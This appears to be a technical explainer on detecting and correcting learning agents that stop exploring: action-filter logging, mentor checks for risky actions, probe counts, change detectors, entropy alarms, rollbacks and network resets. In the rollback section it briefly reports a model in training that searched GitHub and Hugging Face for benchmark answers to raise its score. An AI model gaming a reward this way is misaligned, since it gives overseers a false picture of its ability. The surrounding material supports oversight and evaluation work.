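Blocking an action can also distort the agent's estimates if the software credits each reward to the proposed action instead of the executed one. If A runs each time B is blocked and gives a reward of 0.5, then after 1,000 blocked proposals of B, the agent's estimate for B is also about 0.5. An upper-confidence rule would count 1,000 trials of B and give it almost no bonus for uncertainty, although the agent has never taken B. The software should credit the reward to the executed action and record the block separately.

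A log of executed actions alone is also misleading, because it doesn't show whether the agent stopped proposing alternatives or the filter blocked them. Logging both makes the difference visible:

| Proposed actions | Executed actions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Varied | Varied | The agent is exploring |
| Varied | Nearly always A | The filter is preventing exploration |
| Nearly always A | Nearly always A | The agent has settled on A, rightly or wrongly |
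| Nearly always B | Nearly always A | The agent prefers B, but the filter blocks it |

In the last case, the agent would switch to B as soon as the filter failed. For each block, the log should also record the situation, the filter's version and the reason, so that an overseer can find good actions that the filter keeps rejecting.

### When to send a trial to a mentor or simulator

A card payment company can let through a small random share of the payments it would otherwise reject because it can absorb the losses. Where a trial could cause permanent loss, the designer has to compare that risk with what the agent would learn.

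Consider again the plan to try B 25 times when it has a one in four chance of being better than A, which gives 0.5 per step. With 10,000 steps left, this plan gains about 95 in total reward if B is safe, after subtracting the expected loss during the trials. But there is also a probability p that B is a trap that ends all reward on its first use, which would lose about 5,000. Trying B directly is then worth

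95(1 − p) − 5,000p

A mentor or simulator could first check whether B is a trap. The check counts as a loss of 20 units of reward. The table shows the expected gain over never trying B, assuming the check never rejects a safe action.

| Chance that B is a trap | Try B directly | Check that finds every trap | Check that misses one trap in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 75 | 74 |
| 0.4% | 75 | 75 | 73 |
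| 1% | 44 | 74 | 69 |
| 5% | −160 | 70 | 45 |
| 20% | −924 | 56 | −44 |

Trying B directly beats never trying it as long as p is below about 1.9 percent. But if a perfect check is available, the designer should switch to it once p reaches 20 ÷ 5,000, or 0.4 percent. The check remains worthwhile until p reaches about 79 percent, above which the agent should leave B alone. If the check misses one trap in ten, that upper limit drops to about 13 percent.

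An agent with more time left should ask for help at lower levels of risk. With 100,000 steps left, a permanent loss is ten times as large, so the agent should switch to asking for a check when the risk reaches 0.04 percent. The threshold should also be lower if a failure would harm people in ways the agent's reward doesn't measure. If the designer values the total loss at a million units, the threshold is 0.002 percent.

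These thresholds apply to one action at a time, but small risks add up. An agent that directly tries 200 different actions, each with a 0.3 percent chance of being a trap, has a 45 percent chance of hitting at least one. To keep the total chance of permanent loss below 1 percent, the designer would have to limit each of the 200 trials to a risk of about 0.005 percent and send anything riskier to a mentor or simulator.

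## Testing whether an agent is stuck and correcting it

If the two-action agent has taken A at every step for a month, its choices and rewards look the same whether B is worth 0.4 and the agent is right to avoid it, or B is worth 0.6 and the agent is stuck. Only new trials of B can show what B is worth now, but easier tests can help a designer decide which agents and actions need those trials.

### Counting the actions an agent tries

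The agent's log already records how often it has taken each action and when it last did so. *Can large language models explore in-context?* uses two measures based on this record. A suffix failure at step t means that the agent never takes the best action from step t onward. The minimum fraction is the share of steps spent on the least-used action. The paper multiplies this fraction by the number of actions, so that 1 means a perfectly even spread. If the least-used of five actions accounts for 2 of the first 100 steps, the result is 0.1.

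This figure should fall gradually as the agent drops bad actions. If it falls almost immediately, the agent may have stopped comparing its options too early. If it stays near 1, the agent keeps trying everything and never uses what it has learned. The paper calls this a uniform-like failure.

Designers should look at runs individually, because averages over many runs can hide suffix failures. In Chen and colleagues' untrained model, the share of steps spent on the best arm formed roughly a bell curve across runs. After training, the agent chose the best arm almost always in some runs and very rarely in others. If an agent always chooses the best arm in 70 of 100 runs and never does in the other 30, the average is 70 percent, the same as for an agent that chooses it 70 percent of the time in every run.

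Counting suffix failures requires knowing which action is best, so this measure is mainly useful in test environments. In deployment, the designer can see from the log that the agent neglects B, but not whether neglecting B is a mistake. The designer also has to check that no action filter has been blocking B.

### Restarting the agent

If restarted copies of an agent settle on different actions in the same environment, either the actions are about equally good or some copies are stuck. Each copy also provides data on the reward from the action it settles on. Restarts are easy to run in a simulator, but a designer needs many of them. If 10 percent of runs get stuck, it takes 29 restarts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one stuck run. If none of 20 restarts gets stuck, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language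 Model Agents* (2025) warns against broad claims from only 20 trials and uses them only for relative comparisons.

Agreement between restarts is weaker evidence than disagreement. A greedy two-action agent with a constant step size always ends up on A, so all its copies would agree on the wrong action. Starting copies with different histories can reveal more, because some agents, such as the one-parameter sycophantic agent, tend to keep whichever habit fills their history.

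### Asking what the agent expects

A designer can read a simple agent's estimate of B directly, or ask a language model what reward it expects from B. It also helps to check how many trials the estimate is based on and when the last one took place. An estimate of 0.48 based on one old trial needs checking much more urgently than one based on 400 recent trials.

A designer can also use an agent's predictions to detect a misspecified model. The one-parameter agent predicts 60 percent approval for agreeing and 40 percent for honesty. After some honest answers, these predictions might change to 56 and 44 percent, which still add up to 100. If the sum stays at 100 through repeated updates, the designer should suspect that the model ties the two rates together.

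An agent's prediction shows what it believes, but the belief may be false. A language model's answer may not even reflect how it will act. Akke and colleagues' agents, for example, talked about exploring but chose candidates close to familiar ones.

### Making the avoided action clearly best

In a copy of the environment, the designer can set B's reward to 1 every time and leave A's at 0.5. If the agent still never takes B, it will probably miss smaller improvements too. However, this doesn't prove that the agent is wrong about the original B, because an agent that correctly rejected a B whose reward was 0.4 could fail the same test.

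Many published tests instead make the agent's preferred action worse, so the agent sees that something has changed. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained on data from psychology experiments. One option gave a reward 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and these rates swapped after 50 trials. Centaur's choices shifted only weakly on average. With some random seeds, it kept choosing the originally better option every time, although that option now usually gave no reward.

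Other models adapt well to such changes. In a card-sorting task where the correct rule changes without notice, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that language models typically responded faster than people to both positive and negative feedback. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) uses a similar test that is closer to practical work. It gives an agent many interchangeable tools and, partway through a task, silently changes which group of them works.

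In both tasks, the old choice starts to fail, so passing shows only that an agent reacts to failure. To find out whether it would notice an improvement in an action it avoids, designers need a separate test in which that action improves and the preferred action stays the same.

### How many probes are enough

Required probes are the only one of these tests that measures what B actually pays. Suppose the overseer wants to distinguish a B worth 0.6 from one worth 0.5, the known value of A. The overseer accepts a 5 percent chance of declaring B better when it is only equal, and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a B worth 0.6. The number of trials needed is about

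((1.645 × √0.25 + 0.842 × √0.24) ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 153

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-distribution values for the 5 and 80 percent probabilities. The square roots are the standard deviations of a single reward if B is worth 0.5 or 0.6, and 0.1 is the difference to detect. The overseer would declare B better if it succeeded in at least 87 of 153 trials.

If the agent tries B in 2.5 percent of steps, 153 trials take about 6,100 steps. Smaller differences take much longer to detect. If B were worth 0.55, the overseer would need 617 trials, or about 24,700 steps. If B were worth 0.7, 37 trials would be enough.

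If B is worth 0.4, each probe loses 0.1, so the 153 probes lose about 15 in total, however quickly the agent makes them. If B is worth 0.6, the agent loses reward whenever it doesn't choose B, so a slower test loses more. An agent that probes in 2.5 percent of steps misses about 600 in reward before the test ends, while one that probes in 25 percent misses about 46. A slow rate therefore makes sense mainly when too many bad trials at once would do harm, or when results from a short period might be unrepresentative.

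The overseer can often stop earlier by using a sequential test. A running total starts at 0, rises by 0.182 for each success and falls by 0.223 for each failure. The overseer declares B better if the total reaches 2.77 and stops testing if it falls to −1.56. The error rates are about the same as before, but the test takes only about 100 trials on average if B is worth 0.6. If B is worth 0.4, it takes fewer than 30 on average, which reduces the expected loss to under 3.

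The overseer should average the probe results separately instead of relying on the agent's estimate, because with a step size of 0.2 that estimate would mostly reflect the last few of the 153 trials. Testing many neglected actions also produces false alarms. If 20 actions are all exactly as good as A, testing each with a 5 percent error rate will wrongly identify, on average, one of them as better than A.

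These error rates suit an overseer who wants strong evidence before stepping in. If a wrong switch would do little harm, a shorter block of trials, such as the 25 used earlier, may be enough.

### Detecting changes in neglected actions

A completed test cannot detect later changes. A simple change detector keeps the latest results for each action and compares the average of the newer half with that of the older half. Suppose it keeps 40 results for B and raises an alarm if the two averages differ by more than 0.4. If B's true average stays at 0.4, each comparison has about a 1 percent chance of a false alarm. If B's true average rises to 0.9, the detector has about a 78 percent chance of raising an alarm once it has 20 new results. If 1 percent of steps are probes of B, collecting those results takes about 2,000 steps.

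The detector needs those probes because most good learning rules rarely take an action that looks bad. At its millionth step, an upper-confidence agent tries an action B worth 0.4 about once in 5,000 steps. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) explains that a detector may need only about as many results as the logarithm of the run's length. But without forced exploration, collecting those results for a neglected action can take a fixed share of the run.

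*Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* (2018) combines probes, learning and detection in an algorithm called Monitored UCB:

1. In a set share of steps, the agent samples all actions evenly.
2. In the remaining steps, it uses the upper-confidence rule, based only on results since the last detected change.
3. When an action has enough results since then, the agent tests them for a change. If it finds one, it starts learning afresh.

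Without the fresh start, an upper-confidence agent can keep ranking an action first after that action has become worse. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) constructs such a case.

The designer also has to decide how many probes to use for detection. According to *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019), the total typically grows as the square root of actions × changes × steps. For two actions, ten changes and a million steps, that is about 4,500 probes, ignoring constants. The paper also mentions two situations that need no forced probes. If all actions change at the same moment, the agent can notice the change through the action it already takes, and if rewards can only fall, a neglected action can't have improved.

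Designers rarely know how many changes to expect. *Diminishing Exploration* (Li, Hsieh and Huang, 2024) proposes a schedule of shrinking exploration that doesn't require this number. In simulations, it generally lost less reward than uniform exploration. Agents can also ignore changes that don't affect which action is best. If action B's reward falls from 0.4 to 0.2 while A's stays at 0.5, the agent should still choose A. The Armswitch algorithm in *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2022) therefore retests rejected actions to check whether the best action has changed.

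### When falling entropy is an alarm

During language model training, falling entropy may only mean that the model is making fewer mistakes. *Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats it as an alarm only when the model has also stopped improving. The method compares moving averages of entropy and answer quality with their values a set number of updates earlier. It raises the alarm when, for several checks in a row, entropy has fallen by at least a set amount and answer quality has changed by no more than another set amount.

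Suppose the thresholds are 0.05 for entropy and 0.01 for the average answer score. If entropy falls from 0.30 to 0.22 while the score rises from 0.35 to 0.42, the model is still improving, so there is no alarm. If the score only reaches 0.355 and this pattern lasts for the required number of checks, the alarm goes off.

Tai and colleagues measure answer quality without the extra penalties and bonuses in the training reward, which include a penalty for repeated searches. If that penalty were included, a model that stopped repeating searches could score higher without answering more questions correctly, which would hide the plateau.

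The combined alarm can still go off by mistake when a model has mastered its training problems, since entropy then falls while the score stays near its maximum. It can also miss a collapse if entropy reached its lowest point before monitoring began, because the alarm responds only to a fall in entropy. And it doesn't go off while accuracy is rising, even if rare correct methods are disappearing, so it doesn't replace the count of problems solved at least once in many attempts.

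Simple output checks can catch other failures. In the Clip-Cov run that collapsed, Yu and colleagues saw the share of answers with a final result in the required format fall from 95.2 to 1.0 percent.

### Matching the correction to the cause

Once a test has confirmed a problem, the correction depends on what keeps the agent from using the good action:

| Cause | Typical sign | Correction |
|---|---|---|
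| Frozen estimate | The estimate rises once the agent gets new results | Fresh trials and a longer memory |
| Misspecified model | Predictions stay wrong however many results arrive | A richer model |
| Network that no longer learns well | A new network learns well from the same data | A reset |
| Collapsed policy | Entropy falls, reward stalls and attempts look alike | Rollback and more variety |
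| False stored lesson | The agent takes the action again without the lesson | Deletion or revision |
| Action filter | The log shows proposals of B that the filter blocked | A review of the filter |
| No fault | Probes confirm that B is worse | None, apart from occasional retests |

Fresh trials alone are not enough to correct a frozen estimate. Suppose 92 of the 153 probes of B succeed, which raises the estimate to 0.60. If the agent goes back to a step size of 0.2, a single failure can make it drop B again. If it instead adds each new result to a plain average of all 153, the chance that it ever drops B is about 1 in 400,000, as long as B's success rate stays at 0.6.

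More data doesn't close the gap between a misspecified model's predictions and the results, so the sycophantic agent needs a separate parameter for honesty.

To test whether a stored lesson is keeping an agent from using a helpful action, the designer can run the same tasks with and without the lesson. If removing the lesson leads the agent to use the action and succeed, the lesson was the obstacle. If the agent still avoids the action, deleting the lesson isn't enough, and the designer can try replacing it with a corrected one.

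### Rolling back a collapsed model

A rollback returns training to a saved version from before the collapse. Tai and colleagues used one while training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions by searching the web and examining images. At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. The run proceeded as follows:

1. For steps 1 to 5, the model could use up to 25 rounds of tool calls per attempt, and a stronger model helped to guide its training.
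2. The limit rose to 50 rounds for steps 6 to 15 and to 75 from step 16.
3. Later in training, entropy fell sharply, and reward and validation results stopped improving.
4. The researchers restored the model from step 20, along with the optimizer, the part of the training software that turns errors into parameter changes.
5. They raised the weight of the entropy bonus to 0.005 and reduced the learning rate from 0.000002 to 0.0000015.
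6. They resumed training and reported results from step 25.

Entropy eventually recovered, and the resumed run scored higher in validation than the original. On BrowseComp-V³, a test of multimodal web research, the model scored 42.3 percent with 75 rounds of tool calls and 35.7 percent with 50. This difference comes from the tool limit, so it doesn't measure the benefit of the rollback.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. The researchers rescued only one run, and they changed both the entropy bonus and the learning rate. Part of the improvement could also be luck, since two runs from the same saved version can turn out differently. Resuming several times from step 20, with and without the new settings, would separate these explanations.

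A rise in reward after a rollback also needs checking, because the score can rise without any improvement in research if the model finds the answers online. In one training attempt at step 16, the model searched GitHub and Hugging Face, which host code and datasets, for the question and its answer. For the formal tests, the researchers blocked access to benchmark repositories and public answer pages.

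The case for stopping a stalled run is strong despite the weak evidence, because collecting the attempts for a single training step took 25 minutes on average after step 5. But rolling back to a saved version of the agent can only restore methods that version still uses often enough for training to reinforce.

### Resetting a network

A reset replaces some or all of a network's learned parameters with new random ones. Nikishin and colleagues proposed periodic resets to remedy the primacy bias. The table shows their scores averaged over the middle half of runs, which reduces the influence of extreme results.

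| Agent and tasks | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, simulated movement | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated movement from images | 569 | 762 |

Periodically emptying the replay buffer did great harm, which showed that the stored data was essential. An agent that kept its buffer could regain its earlier performance within a few thousand steps.

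Recent evidence is more mixed. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained SAC agents on three movement tasks with noise in the agents' observations or actions. Resets helped on the two harder tasks but not on the easiest. Averaged over all three tasks, the advantage of resets grew as observations became noisier. Adding layer normalization, which keeps a network's internal signals within a limited range, made resets less effective at every level of observation noise. Bordne and Biedenkapp ran each configuration only five times.

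Bordne and Biedenkapp also measured directly whether a network could still learn. They added random offsets to the network's own outputs, trained it briefly to match the new targets and recorded the percentage of the error that disappeared. If the error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the score is 80 percent. Networks lost most of their ability to learn early in training, but in the worst case the main problem was runaway value estimates.

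Ordinary resets also cause sharp temporary drops in performance, because an untrained network suddenly controls the agent. *AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2025) avoids this by using two networks, one of which acts while the other learns from their shared replay buffer. At regular intervals the networks swap roles, and the one that was acting is reset and relearns in the background. Over four tasks and two training speeds, performance during training was about 38 percent higher than without resets and 12 percent higher than with ordinary resets. In two of the eight combinations of task and speed, ordinary resets did worse than no resets.

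A gentler option is to move each neuron's weights only part of the way towards new random starting values. In *Calibrated Partial Resets*, McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026) move the weights of the least useful neurons furthest. For example, if the reset strength is 5 percent and the new starting value is 0.4, a weight of 2.0 becomes 0.95 × 2.0 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 1.92.

They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot, changing how slippery the floor was every 20 million steps. They defined a collapse as a drop of at least 8,000 points lasting 4 million steps, and none of the new method's 15 runs collapsed over 400 million steps. With a threshold of 4,000 points, the new method still had no collapses, while every method that fully reset neurons collapsed in more than 40 percent of runs. With a threshold of 10,000, two of the full-reset methods had no collapses either, so the size of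 the advantage depends on the definition.

Resetting an agent's network does not add missing evidence to its stored data. If the only evidence about B in that data is one failed trial, a new network will probably learn to avoid B too. It may try B by chance while it is still untrained, but required probes are a more reliable way to collect the missing evidence.

### Checking that the correction lasts

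After a correction, the overseer should stop giving extra help and watch whether the agent keeps using B. The overseer can also test a copy of the agent by giving it four failures of B in a row, a streak that will eventually happen by chance. An agent with a step size of 0.2 will always drop B after this streak, while one that keeps a plain average, with 92 successes in 153 trials so far, will lower its estimate only to 0.586.

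*Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026) uses measures that suit a test of whether an agent is stuck. In its simulation, each agent had 300 steps to settle into a habit before the environment began to penalize it. The share of time agents spent in the old habit fell from 94 to 6 percent. They took a median of 152 steps to adopt a new habit, which counted only if it lasted at least 20 steps, and their behaviour then became stable again. All 150 agents switched, but the comparison agents could not apply the feedback at all, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well other agents would adapt.

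For B, too, a designer can record how often the agent returns to its old choice, how long it takes to switch and whether the new choice lasts. The observation period should be much longer than the agent's effective memory. If 300 independent test runs show no relapse, the designer can be 95 percent confident that the relapse rate under those conditions is below about 1 percent.

The correction should also work for actions the overseer didn't test. Suppose an agent has wrongly abandoned ten tools. The overseer can correct its beliefs about five and see whether it retries the others. If it doesn't, the overseer has fixed five estimates but not the rule that made the agent stop exploring.

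New tests should also vary the names and order of the tools and the timing of changes. An agent that always sees a reversal at step 50 may just learn to switch at step 50. Some of the avoided tools should really be broken, because an agent that returns to every tool it once rejected could pass the other tests without learning to tell working tools from broken ones.
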